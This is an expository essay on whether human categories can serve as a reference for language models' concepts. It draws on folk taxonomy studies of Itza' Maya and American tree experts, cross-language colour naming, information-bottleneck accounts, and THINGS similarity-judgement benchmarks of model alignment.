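| Group | Chose the more diverse pair |
|---|---|
| Michigan students (mammals) | 96% |
| Taxonomists (trees) | 86% |
| Landscapers (trees) | 71% |
| Itza' Maya (mammals) | 35% |
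| Maintenance workers (trees) | 27% |

Almost all the maintenance workers chose the birches, often reasoning that birches catch diseases easily and are widely planted. A few argued, as some Itza' did about palms, that disease passes more readily from a big tree to a small one than the reverse. Being Maya or American therefore can't explain the pattern, and neither can expertise alone. Having a college degree made no reliable difference among the experts. Coley and colleagues speculate that people who learn about trees formally are more used to broad taxonomic categories than people who learn on the job.

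The later chapter by Coley and colleagues reports that tree experts as a whole did not choose the diverse pair significantly more often than chance. A reference built from that average would show no preference among tree experts, although the taxonomists and the maintenance workers had strong and opposite preferences.

Even one person may not reason the same way each time. Medin and Atran describe an expert who chose a disease of river birch as the greater threat to other trees because birches are so susceptible. On the next question, he chose a disease of the ginkgo because ginkgos are so resistant that anything able to infect them must be powerful. He said he seemed to have contradicted himself, although both answers still felt right. The two answers are compatible, but no fixed table of distances between trees would produce both.

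Experts also sorted trees differently in a 1997 study by Medin, Lynch and colleagues. Landscapers grouped trees largely by their use in landscaping. Taxonomists and maintenance workers relied more on physical features, though the two groups weighted those features differently. The groupings helped predict how taxonomists and maintenance workers reasoned about new properties, but not how landscapers did. The landscapers apparently sorted the trees in a way that suited their work, then reasoned on a different basis when the question changed.

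Experts and novices also disagreed about which trees are the best examples of a tree. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees. Experts favoured trees that came close to an ideal, such as tall ones without undesirable traits, while the best predictor of novices' ratings was how common the tree's name is. Similarity to other trees, which many theories of categories say makes a tree a good example, did not determine either group's ratings. The Itza' likewise consider the jaguar one of the truest mammals, although it is hardly an average one. A researcher who treats the centre of a model's "tree" category as its best example is relying on a theory that doesn't fit these people's judgments.

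### The same birds and the same lakes

López and colleagues' two groups sorted different mammals, which complicates the comparison. Bailenson and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone the same pictures of 104 Chicago-area birds and 104 Guatemalan ones. Medin and Atran report how closely each group's sorting correlated with scientific classification:

| Group | Chicago-area birds | Guatemalan birds |
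|---|---|---|
| American novices | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| American bird experts | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Itza' Maya | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The Itza' sorted birds more like scientific taxonomy than the American novices did, even when the birds were from Chicago and unfamiliar to the Itza'. They had not studied scientific taxonomy, so their experience with other birds must have taught them which features to look for. The novices saw the same pictures but missed much of the structure, which counts against the idea that natural groups are obvious to anyone who looks. The three groups shared an overall consensus, but on the Chicago birds, members of each group also agreed with one another more than that consensus predicted, as in the middle case of the eigenvalue table.

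Research in Wisconsin compared Menominee anglers with white American "majority-culture" anglers from neighboring Shawano County, who had similar experience of the same local fish. According to Medin and Atran, experts in both groups reasoned mainly from ecology and causes, and neither group showed a diversity effect. But the Menominee were much more likely to sort fish by ecology, and this difference held across a broad range of expertise. They also rated the sturgeon a better example of a fish than the other anglers did. Some Menominee regard the sturgeon as sacred, and the tribe holds a sturgeon ceremony each spring.

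Later experiments by Medin and colleagues suggest that majority-culture fish experts had much of the same knowledge as Menominee experts about how fish species affect one another, but reached it less readily. The Menominee reported more relations when the experts answered quickly, but the difference largely disappeared when the researchers slowed the pace. A language model might also reveal different knowledge depending on the question, so researchers who use only one kind of prompt could mistake a difference in access for a difference in concepts.

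Commercial fishermen in another study could switch between two ways of organising sea creatures. Shafto and Coley told them that two creatures shared either an unspecified property or a disease and asked which others would have it too. The later chapter by Coley and colleagues reports that the fishermen extended the unspecified property to similar species and the disease up the food chain, to animals that eat the infected ones. Undergraduates relied on similarity in both cases. A researcher comparing a model with the fishermen would need to decide which of these patterns to use. An ordinary distance table couldn't represent the food chain pattern, because infection passes only from prey to predator.

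### Why is the cassowary not a bird?

These differences bear on an old dispute in anthropology, which Atran (1999), in *Folkbiology*, describes as one between universalists and relativists. Universalists think people's needs have only a marginal influence on the structure of folk taxonomies, while relativists think interest, experience and use shape the categories themselves.

The best-known relativist example comes from Ralph Bulmer, who asked in 1967 why the Karam of New Guinea (now usually spelled Kalam) don't count the cassowary as a bird. Cassowaries can't fly and look unlike other birds, but Bulmer argued that the category also depends on how the Kalam treat the animal, which has a special ritual place as a prized object of the hunt.

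Other relativist arguments concern ordinary use. Hunn's earlier perceptual model based folk generics on visible clusters, but in 1982 he argued that usefulness also affects which organisms people name and distinguish. Roy Ellen, who worked with the Nuaulu of eastern Indonesia, went further, arguing that people classify differently as the context changes. If Ellen is right, an anthropologist who records a single fixed taxonomy has partly created it.

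Universalists accept that people have many special-purpose groupings, such as edible and inedible or wild and domestic, but reply that these exist alongside a single general-purpose taxonomy, which people use to make inferences about all sorts of properties. The fishermen's reasoning fits this reply well, since they used similarity when they knew nothing about the property and the food chain when it was a disease. The landscapers did not rely on their own groupings when reasoning, which is at least compatible with the reply.

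The special-purpose explanation fits the Itza' and Menominee less well, because their groupings partly reflected ecology even though nobody had asked them to sort for a particular purpose. No evidence could show that ecology shapes the general taxonomy if every ecological group, including the Itza' group of tree-dwellers, counted as special-purpose.

Atran, a universalist, now concedes to the relativists that taxonomy determines how people reason about nature less strongly than he once claimed. He still considers the Itza' taxonomy general-purpose, but says that it supports inferences "relative to human interests", whereas scientific taxonomy is meant to leave those interests out. This makes the universalist and relativist positions on broad groups hard to tell apart. The universalist case remains much stronger for folk generics, which few relativists dispute.

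### "Similar" or "together by nature"?

The dispute also depends on how researchers collect the data. Medin and Atran first asked Itza' participants to group the animals that were most "similar" or "alike", copying the instructions other researchers had given Americans. The participants disagreed with one another and often explained their choices by use. Some grouped horses with cows but not with tapirs, because tapirs don't carry loads. Others grouped tapirs with cows but not with horses, because people don't eat horses at festivals.

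The researchers then learned from interviews that the Itza' consider the horse and the tapir "companions by nature". When the researchers asked which animals "go together by nature", the Itza' produced taxonomies like those found elsewhere. American students gave much the same groupings under either instruction, so tests on Americans alone would not have revealed that the wording mattered.

The researchers kept the wording that produced agreement and a familiar kind of taxonomy, so the familiarity of the result is weaker evidence for universalism than it first appears. There is independent evidence that the Itza' group the horse with the tapir. When the Spanish brought horses in the sixteenth century, the Itza' identified them as a kind of tapir, and they still call the horse *tzimin* and the tapir *tzimin-che'*, "forest *tzimin*". Zoologists also place both animals among the odd-toed hoofed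 mammals. Since the two have almost opposite uses, usefulness can't explain the shared name. But one pair of names doesn't show whether the rest of the taxonomy depends on the wording.

### What counts as an animal?

People disagree even about the broadest categories, which researchers often treat as the safest. Atran points out that English speakers use "animal" in at least three ways: for all animals including humans, for all except humans, and for mammals alone. "Plant" can cover the whole plant kingdom or only the plants that aren't trees. Someone who says that an oak is a tree and not a plant may be using the narrower sense correctly, even though the statement is wrong in botany.

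The groups just below this level also vary between peoples. The Rangi of Tanzania, like the ancient Hebrews, put reptiles and amphibians in a category of creeping things with insects and worms. The Itza' put reptiles and amphibians with mammals, as four-footed animals. Most Western cultures did the same until recently, so a model that groups lizards with dogs would match an older European classification better than the present one. The Rofaifo of New Guinea group cassowaries with mammals, while the Itza' group bats with birds.

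Labels can change as people encounter new organisms. English colonists in North America called maize "Indian corn", treating it as a kind of wheat, while the Maya called wheat "Castilian maize". Maize later became so important in the colonies that Americans now use "corn" for maize alone. If a model were trained on several centuries of English text, "corn" would refer to different plants in its training data.

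Differences in how people classify organisms affect even a simple probe for "animal". If the researcher leaves humans out of the category, a model that groups people with chimpanzees will score lower, even though zoologists group them the same way.

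## Can category data from many languages serve as the standard?

Since even "animal" has different boundaries in different communities, researchers could use the whole range of human taxonomies as the standard instead of looking for a single correct one. A model's categories would then count as human-like if they resembled those of some community, or if they followed the general rules common to all communities' categories. This approach needs comparable data from many languages, which exist for colour but, so far, hardly at all for living things.

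### 330 chips, 110 languages

Colour suits comparisons across languages because researchers can show everyone the same samples. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared colour words in 20 languages, using speakers who lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and were mostly bilingual. In the follow-up, the World Color Survey, linguists and anthropologists asked speakers of 110 unwritten languages to name 330 coloured chips. The number of basic colour terms varied greatly, but languages with similar numbers of terms tended to divide the chips in similar ways.

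The survey left out English, Spanish and other languages with many speakers, partly because global contact might have made their colour terms alike. *Studying the Effect of Globalization on Color Perception using Multilingual Online Recruitment* (Niedermann, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking 2,280 internet users to name the same chips in 22 languages, and found that the languages still divided the colours differently.

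Languages also differ in how many colour names they need. *Colour in Translation* (Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) estimated the smallest vocabulary that covers the full range of colours in each of five groups: 47 names for American English, 32 for British English, 32 for Greek, 27 for French and 7 for the language of the Himba of Namibia. The Himba word *serandu* covers both red and pink, while Greek has separate basic words for light and dark blue. If the American and British samples are comparable, English colour terms are not a single standard either.

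### One model, several colour maps

Niedermann and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4, using colour codes instead of chips. GPT-4 divided the colours differently depending on the language of the question, and it tended to use more terms in languages where people also used more. Overall, though, it used more terms than people did.

More recent tests show how much the result depends on the language and the colours. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed plain squares of 957 colours to six models that accept images. The six models had 22 colour terms in common in Chinese and 21 in English, but only 13 in Spanish and 6 or 7 in French, Italian and Portuguese. The researchers attribute the gap to training data. Because a term counts only if every model used it, one model with poor Italian would lower the Italian figure.

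In English, the AI models agreed with people on 83% to 100% of 111 typical colours. On the full set of 330 colour chips, agreement fell to between 64% and 83%, but this was agreement with two computer models of human colour naming, not with people directly. A benchmark containing only good examples of colours such as red and blue would therefore make the AI models seem more human-like than one that also included the colours in between.

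These experiments test the words a model produces. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) instead examines six models' internal representations of colour descriptions in ten languages. It compares the distances between colours in one language with the distances in another, and with those in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement between languages was 0.56 to 0.71 at the models' first layer and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last. Agreement with CIELAB generally stayed between 0 and 0.2.

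So a model can arrange colours similarly in several languages without arranging them as people see them. Loyola and colleagues attribute the early agreement to features of text, such as pieces of words that several languages share. Agreement across languages inside a model is therefore not good evidence of a universal human concept. But a model with low CIELAB scores can still contain information about colour. A linear probe on one model's sixth layer distinguished warm from cool colours with 96.7% accuracy.

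### The price of a word

Colour systems vary, but not without limit. No language in the survey would be expected to have one word for yellow and purple and another for green and pink. The efficient-coding account explains this as a compromise between a simple vocabulary and an informative one. Its usual form is the Information Bottleneck, a method for compressing one kind of information while keeping what it reveals about another. An efficient naming system has the lowest possible value of:

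F_β[q] = I_q(M; W) − β I_q(W; U)

Here q is the naming system, which gives the probability that a speaker will use each word for each meaning. M is the meaning the speaker has in mind, W is the word, and U is the set of things or features that the meaning is about. Each meaning is a probability distribution over U rather than a single point, because people perceive and remember things imprecisely.

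The first term, I_q(M; W), is the system's complexity. It measures in bits how much the word depends on the exact meaning, so it is zero if people use one word for everything. The second term, I_q(W; U), is accuracy, or how much a listener can learn about U from the word. β sets the weight of accuracy relative to simplicity. Both terms depend on how often people need to express each meaning.

Suppose people talk equally often about trout, salmon, robins and sparrows. A speaker thinking of a trout gives 70% probability to trout, 30% to salmon and none to the birds, and the other three meanings follow the same pattern. Four possible naming systems score as follows, where a lower F is better.

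| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | F when β = 1.2 | F when β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish; birds | 1 | 1 | −0.20 | −9.00 |
| Trout and robin; salmon and sparrow | 1 | 0.12 | 0.86 | −0.19 |
| A word for each | 2 | 1.12 | 0.66 | −9.19 |

The second and third systems are equally complex, but a listener learns very little from a word that means "trout or robin". Separate words for all four animals are the best of these systems only when β is above about 8.4. The account therefore allows languages to differ in how many words they have, but predicts that they will avoid categories like "trout or robin". In 2018 Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the colour systems of English and the World Color Survey languages came close to the theoretical optimum.

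*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes how researchers have since applied the method to pronouns, tense, and words such as "this" and "that". Each application needs a choice of U and an estimate of how often people need each meaning. Colour has a standard perceptual space that can serve as U, but most domains do not. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) says that existing applications "often rely on ad hoc choices".

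### Bottles, fish and wugs

In *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019) applied the method beyond colour. They began with the names that Dutch and French speakers gave to pictures of 192 household containers. For U they used the containers, and they based the similarities on how a separate group of 65 Dutch speakers sorted the pictures into piles.

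Dutch and French both came close to the optimum. Their inefficiency, the gap between their score and the best possible one (divided by β), was 0.16 to 0.18. When the researchers shuffled which containers went with which names, the average inefficiency was about 0.3, and none of the 10,000 shuffled versions of either language did as well as the real one. The researchers had estimated how often people need each meaning partly from the naming data, which could have favoured the real languages, but they got similar results when they treated all meanings as equally common. The two languages are closely related, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about languages in general.

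For animals, Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the theory with a sequence that Cecil Brown proposed in 1984 after studying 144 languages. According to Brown, languages begin with no words for life forms. They first add "fish", "bird" and "snake", then "mammal" and "wug", with no fixed order within each group. "Wug", from "worm" and "bug", covers worms and small insects.

The researchers had no detailed naming data from those languages, so they calculated which categories would be efficient at each level of complexity. They used 113 kinds of animal and 757 features that Dutch speakers had listed for those animals, such as "is big" and "is edible". The first efficient division separated fish from everything else. The second added a category for wugs, and the third separated birds from mammals.

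This matches Brown's sequence only loosely. Starting with fish is weak support, since three of Brown's five categories could come first. The wug category appears before the bird category, which contradicts the sequence, and no snake category appears, although the data included snakes. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that the Dutch features may explain the mismatch. Brown's sequence is also an uncertain basis for comparison, because critics, including Eugene Hunn, argued in 1984 that the data behind it were not accurate enough. Neither sequence has an obvious place for the Anindilyakwa category *wurrajija*, which combines birds with bats and most insects.

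Zaslavsky and colleagues wrote that a proper test would need "fine-grained cross-linguistic animal naming data", comparable to the data for colours and containers. Such data still seem to be missing. In the 2026 version of *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) say they know of no equivalent to the World Color Survey outside colour, and that a lack of good data from native speakers makes similar work hard in other domains. The closest substitute may be Wilson and Kemp's bird names from seven languages, but their analysis, unlike the colour and container studies, did not use how many people chose each name.

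### Within the human range

With enough data, researchers could test whether a model's categories fall within the range of efficient human systems, rather than whether they match those of one language. Imel and Zaslavsky made the one-language comparison with 39 models, since overtaken by newer ones, by asking them to name the 330 survey chips using 14 English colour terms. Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came close to English speakers' answers, but many others did not.

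Two of the poorer matches to English, Olmo 2 32B and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, produced colour categories that looked more like those of Mayoruna, an Amazonian language in the survey. These models might pass if the standard were the range of human languages. But the resemblance is based on how the colour maps look, and a similar-looking map is easier to find when there are 110 languages to choose from.

Imel and Zaslavsky also tested whether models would develop efficient categories on their own. They gave a model a few colours, written as lists of numbers and paired with random made-up names. The model used these examples to name all 330 chips, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. After up to 13 rounds, the naming systems had become more efficient and more like those of human languages. Gemini 2.0's systems covered much the same range of complexity as those of the survey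 languages, while the other three models in this experiment ended with simpler systems.

The researchers conclude that the models have a human-like bias towards efficiency and don't merely copy colour terms from their training data. The made-up names make simple copying less likely, and the instructions never said that the numbers were colours. But Gemini struggled when the researchers described circles as pairs of numbers, and succeeded only when they showed it pictures. They suggest that online text connects colour codes, but not the numbers for the circles, with what people see. If so, the colour result probably also depended on knowledge from human text.

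An earlier experiment gives another reason to suspect this. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2024) reports that neural networks developed efficient, human-like colour terms when they both learned from earlier networks and communicated with each other. Learning alone did not produce the same result. Language models may not have needed to communicate with each other because they had already learned from people who communicate.

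A model could pass such a test and still differ from people in important ways. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) used a related measure of how well categories balance compression and meaning. Clusters formed from language models' representations scored better than human categories at every number of clusters tested. The models differed from people by being more efficient on this measure, so efficiency alone is too weak a standard.

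Someone must also choose U for the test, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference. A word that covers lungfish and humans but not salmon can be informative if U records evolutionary descent, but a word for lungfish and salmon will be more useful if U records body shape and habitat. Zaslavsky and colleagues used features from Dutch speakers, so scoring a model against their optimum would partly measure its agreement with Dutch speakers about animals. Using the model's own representations as U would avoid this, but then a model that represents animals very strangely could pass by naming them efficiently according to those representations.

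A model whose categories fall within the human range may still not suit users who speak a particular language. An assistant that used English colour words with Mayoruna boundaries would have a humanly possible colour system but would still confuse English speakers. The test also covers only naming, so it would miss differences in reasoning like those between the Itza' elders and the Michigan students.

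### Does "dog" mean the same as "chien"?

Text lets researchers compare far more words than any naming experiment has covered. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using word embeddings (word2vec-style vectors) trained on each language's Wikipedia.

To compare "beautiful" with French *beau*, they took the English words closest to "beautiful" and checked whether their translations were equally close to *beau*. In English, "beautiful" has a similarity of 0.55 to "colourful", 0.53 to "love" and 0.51 to "delicate". In French, the figures are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. They correlated the two sets of similarities, repeated the calculation starting from the French word's neighbours, and averaged the two results to get the alignment. An alignment of 1 would mean the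 two words relate to their neighbours in the same way.

| Meaning | Average alignment across languages |
|---|---|
| Best-aligned number, time and family words | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Wind | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

These figures should be compared with 0.53, the average alignment between two collections of English text, rather than with 1. Even so, the figures for "feather" and "branch" are surprisingly low for things that people can see almost anywhere. Thompson and colleagues found no reliable link between alignment and how concrete a word is. The best-aligned words belong to small, orderly systems, such as words for close relatives, which differ mainly by sex and generation.

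Words aligned better between languages whose speakers had similar cultures, even after the researchers controlled for distance and shared linguistic history. The researchers take this as evidence against the view that words label a ready-made set of universal concepts. But alignment depends on what people write about a thing as well as where they draw the boundaries of its category. Writers in one country may describe dogs as pets while writers in another describe them as herders, even if they all agree about which animals are dogs. The low score for "dog" is therefore compatible with the strong agreement anthropologists have found on folk generics. The languages also came from a database for northern Eurasia, which leaves out Itza' Maya and Anindilyakwa.

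A more basic problem with using these results to judge a language model is that the embeddings are themselves a simple language model. The comparison would partly test whether two programs had learned the same patterns from similar text. A low score might mean only that the newer model had learned more than which words occur together. Wang, Qin and Liu's comparison of 81 languages has the same weakness because it relied on two multilingual models.

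Thompson and colleagues checked their measure against people's ratings of how similar translations are in meaning. The correlation was 0.33 for 201 Dutch–English pairs and 0.29 for 192 Japanese–English pairs. For the Dutch–English pairs, it rose to 0.60 when they averaged the words within each subject area. The measure reflects human judgements, but much more reliably for groups of words than for single words. Asking speakers directly would be a better way to judge a single concept, such as a model's concept of a feather.

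### What kinds of dog are there?

In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) gave 365 Italian speakers everyday categories such as "dog", "fir" and "glass" and asked them to name as many kinds of each as they could. The study covered 187 categories. It extends the comparison to narrower categories, roughly the level of Berlin's folk specifics, which studies of models have mostly ignored.

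Eight models did the same task. The researchers compared the five kinds that people named most readily with the five that each model named most readily. The best model, Nemo 12B, matched 24% of people's answers on average, and the worst matched 10%. For dogs, people's top five were the labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. Nemo's top five had the beagle and Siberian husky in place of the dachshund and chihuahua.

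Many of the mismatches are not mistakes, since a husky is as much a dog as a dachshund is. The scoring also required the same wording. The 24% figure has no human comparison, so if two groups of Italians shared only half of their top five answers, the model would be closer to people than the figure suggests. Other answers were plainly wrong, such as kinds of fir that models invented by recombining parts of real names. Depending on the model, 18% to 47% of answers never appeared in a large collection of Italian text.

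The models did better when they had to recognise a category from a list of its kinds. They chose the right everyday category, such as "fir", 84% to 98% of the time, but the right broad one, such as "plant", only 38% to 64% of the time, even though there were 187 everyday categories and only 12 broad ones to choose from. Wording probably explains part of the gap, since the Italian for "Christmas tree", *abete di Natale*, contains the word for "fir" but not the word for "plant". The same kind of clue complicated Atran and colleagues' experiment with white oaks.

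A model would sometimes match people more closely if it named fewer real examples. Llama 3.1 70B named 26 real kinds of orchid, while the Italian speakers named only five. If the standard is what comes to people's minds, the other 21 count against the model, though a botanist or a florist might recognise them all.

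## Can people's similarity judgements replace a taxonomy?

People can judge which things are alike without anyone first deciding whether a whale is a fish, so similarity judgements seem to avoid the choice between taxonomies. Researchers now use THINGS, a large collection of these judgements, to score and train models. But its 1,854 objects come from a list of English nouns, and the people who judged them disagreed so often that there may be no single set of human concepts for a model to match.

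### Three pictures at a time

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees photographs of three objects and clicks on the one that seems not to belong. Hebart, Contier and colleagues collected the 4.7 million choices through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and described them in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (2023). The 12,340 workers earned $0.10 for every 20 choices, and a typical choice took just under three seconds. The researchers didn't tell them what should make an object odd. They asked for the workers' gender, ethnicity and, later, age, but not their country. Most of the workers probably lived in the United States, as most of the platform's workers do.

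Whether people pair two pictures depends on the third. They pair a dolphin with a salmon when the third picture is a bicycle, but might not when it is a cow. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025) therefore defines the similarity of two objects as the probability that people will pair them across many third objects.

The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and the choices cover less than half a percent of them. To fill the gaps, Hebart and colleagues fitted a sparse embedding, which gives each object a short list of numbers. None of the numbers is negative, and most are close to zero. The similarity S of two objects is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the probability that people choose c as the odd one out from a, b and c is:

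P(c) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

Suppose there are only two dimensions, one for animals and one for water. An owl might be (1.5, 0), a duck (1, 1) and a canoe (0, 1). The similarities are 1.5 for owl and duck, 1 for duck and canoe, and 0 for owl and canoe. The formula predicts that 55% of people will choose the canoe as the odd one out, 33% the owl and 12% the duck. To fit the embedding, a program adjusts all the numbers to make people's real choices more probable, while a penalty pushes unhelpful numbers towards zero.

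An earlier set of 1.46 million choices gave 49 dimensions, and the full set gave 66. The 66 dimensions correctly predicted 64% of choices that the program had not used, compared with 33% for guessing.

### The best possible score

A score of 64% is better than it sounds, because people don't all choose the same object. If 60% choose the canoe, 30% the owl and 10% the duck, a model that always answers "canoe" will be right 60% of the time, and no fixed answer can do better. The noise ceiling is the score a perfect model would get. Here it is the share of people who choose the most popular answer, averaged over many triplets.

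Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, estimated the highest accuracy a model can reach if it gives everyone the same answer. They used 1,000 triplets that 30 people had judged, and predicted each person's answer from the majority of the other 29. The predictions were right 67.8% of the time, so the embedding's 64% is close to the limit.

### The word list behind the pictures

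The participants could judge similarity however they liked, but only among the objects the researchers showed them. *THINGS* (Hebart, Dickter and colleagues, 2019) started with about 40,000 American English words and expressions that people had rated for concreteness. Keeping only concrete nouns left 8,671, and removing unsuitable ones by hand left 3,397. The researchers then used WordNet to merge synonyms and to separate meanings, such as the two kinds of "bat", which left 3,228 candidates.

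In the last step, Mechanical Turk workers named a picture of each candidate. The researchers dropped 1,374 candidates because too few workers gave the intended name. For 706 of these, people used a broader word, such as "bird" for a blue jay. The remaining objects are therefore at the level American workers use for naming. If Itza' elders, who readily name folk generics, had named the pictures instead, many of the dropped plants and animals might have stayed.

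Living things are also scarce in THINGS. About 11% of the objects are animate, counting humans and their body parts, and WordNet classes 174 of the 1,854 as animals. A random triplet contains three of these animals about once in 1,230 draws, so only around 3,800 of the 4.7 million choices should compare only animals. Far more triplets contain two animals and an artefact, and these mainly test whether people group animals together. The embedding can still combine indirect evidence, and the larger set of choices improved its predictions of similarity within categories in seven of eight other datasets. But THINGS contains little direct evidence about whether people would group a bat with a sparrow or with a mouse.

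Hebart and colleagues also used categories after people had judged similarity. They asked workers what category each object belonged to, kept the 27 most common answers, and then looked up the members of those categories in WordNet.

| Category | Objects according to workers | Objects according to WordNet | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 95 | 174 | 94 |
| Bird | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| Tool | 51 | 50 | 25 |
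| Container | 28 | 139 | 23 |

The gap for animals arises partly because workers usually gave each object one label. They might call a robin a bird, while WordNet counts it as both a bird and an animal. Single labels can't explain the gap for tools, where the two lists are almost the same length but share only half their members. The researchers call some popular beliefs incorrect, such as the belief that a peanut is a nut rather than a legume, and offer WordNet's categories partly as a remedy. A later experiment, *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (2026), takes the 27 categories as given for its 190 objects.

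The dimensions need labels too, because the fitting produces only numbers. Researchers look at the objects with the highest values on each dimension and choose a description such as "animal-related", "green" or "dessert". But English speakers use "animal" in several senses. If a dimension were high for mammals and low for insects, the label "animal-related" would make the category look broader than the one people had used.

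### Models take the test

Du and colleagues compared people's choices with those of ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, two models that newer systems have long since overtaken. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) report in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that the study analysed 4.7 million judgements about the THINGS objects and fitted a 66-dimensional embedding to each group's choices. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret, closely matched the human ones, and also matched activity in brain regions that respond strongly to faces and places.

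This is good evidence that the models divided everyday objects into broadly the same kinds as people did. It is weaker evidence about finer divisions, since random triplets mostly combine unrelated things. A model could do well by separating animals, vehicles and food, even if it grouped the animals in an unusual way.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 language models on 128 THINGS objects to find out which properties of a model predict a good match with people. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. The researchers turned each model's answers into a 30-dimensional embedding, then rotated, shifted and scaled it to fit the human embedding as closely as possible. A model's score was the share of variation in the human embedding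 that its fitted embedding explained.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a high score. Wider internal layers and the ability to read longer texts also helped. Larger models scored higher on average, but size had no clear effect once the researchers adjusted for the other properties. Training on images had no effect before this adjustment and a negative effect after it, although the sample contained few models trained on images.

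The effect of instruction tuning may reflect how well models answer questions rather than how human-like their concepts are. The embeddings came from answers to written questions, so a model that understood the objects but handled the questions badly would seem to have less human-like concepts. Studdiford and colleagues argue that giving people and models a similar task makes the comparison fair. Using a similar task does avoid having to choose a layer inside each model, but it can't separate what a model represents from how well it answers. Testing the internal representations of the same models before and after tuning would help distinguish the two.

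A high score also doesn't require a sophisticated model. FastText, an older method similar to word2vec, did notably well, and some open models beat GPT-5.4 despite scoring much lower on a reasoning benchmark. These results resemble Nava and Wyart's finding that word counts reproduce much of WordNet's structure. When Studdiford and colleagues grouped the objects by category, the models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food.

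### Training on human judgements

Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used people's similarity judgements to change vision models, with a method called AligNet that was published in *Nature* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences (MPI CBS) explains the method in its article *When AI "thinks" like us* (2025). The researchers first trained a "teacher" model to imitate people's similarity judgements. The teacher then produced similarity judgements for a large set of images, and the researchers used these to adjust "student" models that could already recognise images well. This took far less computing than training the students from scratch.

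For the test, about 500 people judged similarity at several levels, from very broad categories to fine distinctions and the boundaries between categories. The student models' agreement with people on the broad comparisons rose by up to 93.5% from its starting level. The models also improved by 25% to 150% on practical tasks, so moving towards human judgements did not reduce their accuracy.

In some cases the students surpassed the reliability of the human ratings. This is possible because a model that learns the majority view can predict people better than they predict one another. In the canoe example, two randomly chosen people give the same answer only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), while a model that always gives the most popular answer agrees with a random person 60% of the time. Testing at several levels requires someone to decide which pictures differ broadly and which differ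 finely, so this benchmark also relies on categories.

### Can the best fit be the wrong model?

Many researchers adjust a model's representations before comparing them with people's, because the representations might contain the right information but with the wrong emphasis. A common method is to fit a linear transformation, a grid of weights that stretches, shrinks and mixes the model's numbers. If a model describes each picture with 1,000 numbers, the grid contains a million weights.

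Avitan and Golan tested whether the best score after fitting identifies the right model. They fitted 20 vision models to the human choices, then used one of the fitted models to generate artificial choices with as much randomness as people's. Next, they fitted all 20 models from scratch to the artificial choices. The model that had generated the choices should have predicted them best. They repeated the test with each model generating the choices.

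Even with 4.2 million artificial choices for fitting, the model that had generated the choices was the best fit less than 80% of the time. With 100,000, a more typical size for an experiment, it was the best fit less than half the time. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. One version of OpenAI's CLIP model was often the best fit when another model had generated the choices. Giving every model the same number of weights didn't help. The best-fitting model had learned from the same type of data as the source (labelled images, unlabelled images or images with text) only 73.7% of the time.

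Fitting makes the right model harder to identify because it moves different models towards the same human pattern. The models that changed most were generally the hardest to identify afterwards. Allowing less adjustment made the right model easier to identify, but the models predicted human choices less well. On the real human data, several fully adjusted models came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others.

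Real comparisons are harder still, because the human mind is not one of the 20 candidates. A high score after fitting shows only that a model contains information useful for predicting people's choices. The model may not have organised the objects as people do before the fitting.

### A deer changes the answer

All these comparisons give each object a fixed position, but the importance of a feature can change with the situation. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) used data from an earlier experiment in which people saw a picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The researchers turned each trial into six odd-one-out problems, each containing the two chosen pictures and one of the six rejected ones, with the central picture as the context.

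In one problem, the pictures showed a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, and the context was a deer. Without the context, a model picked the dog as the odd one out, because the cart and the canoe are both vehicles. People had grouped the cart with the dog, presumably because the deer drew attention to the horse.

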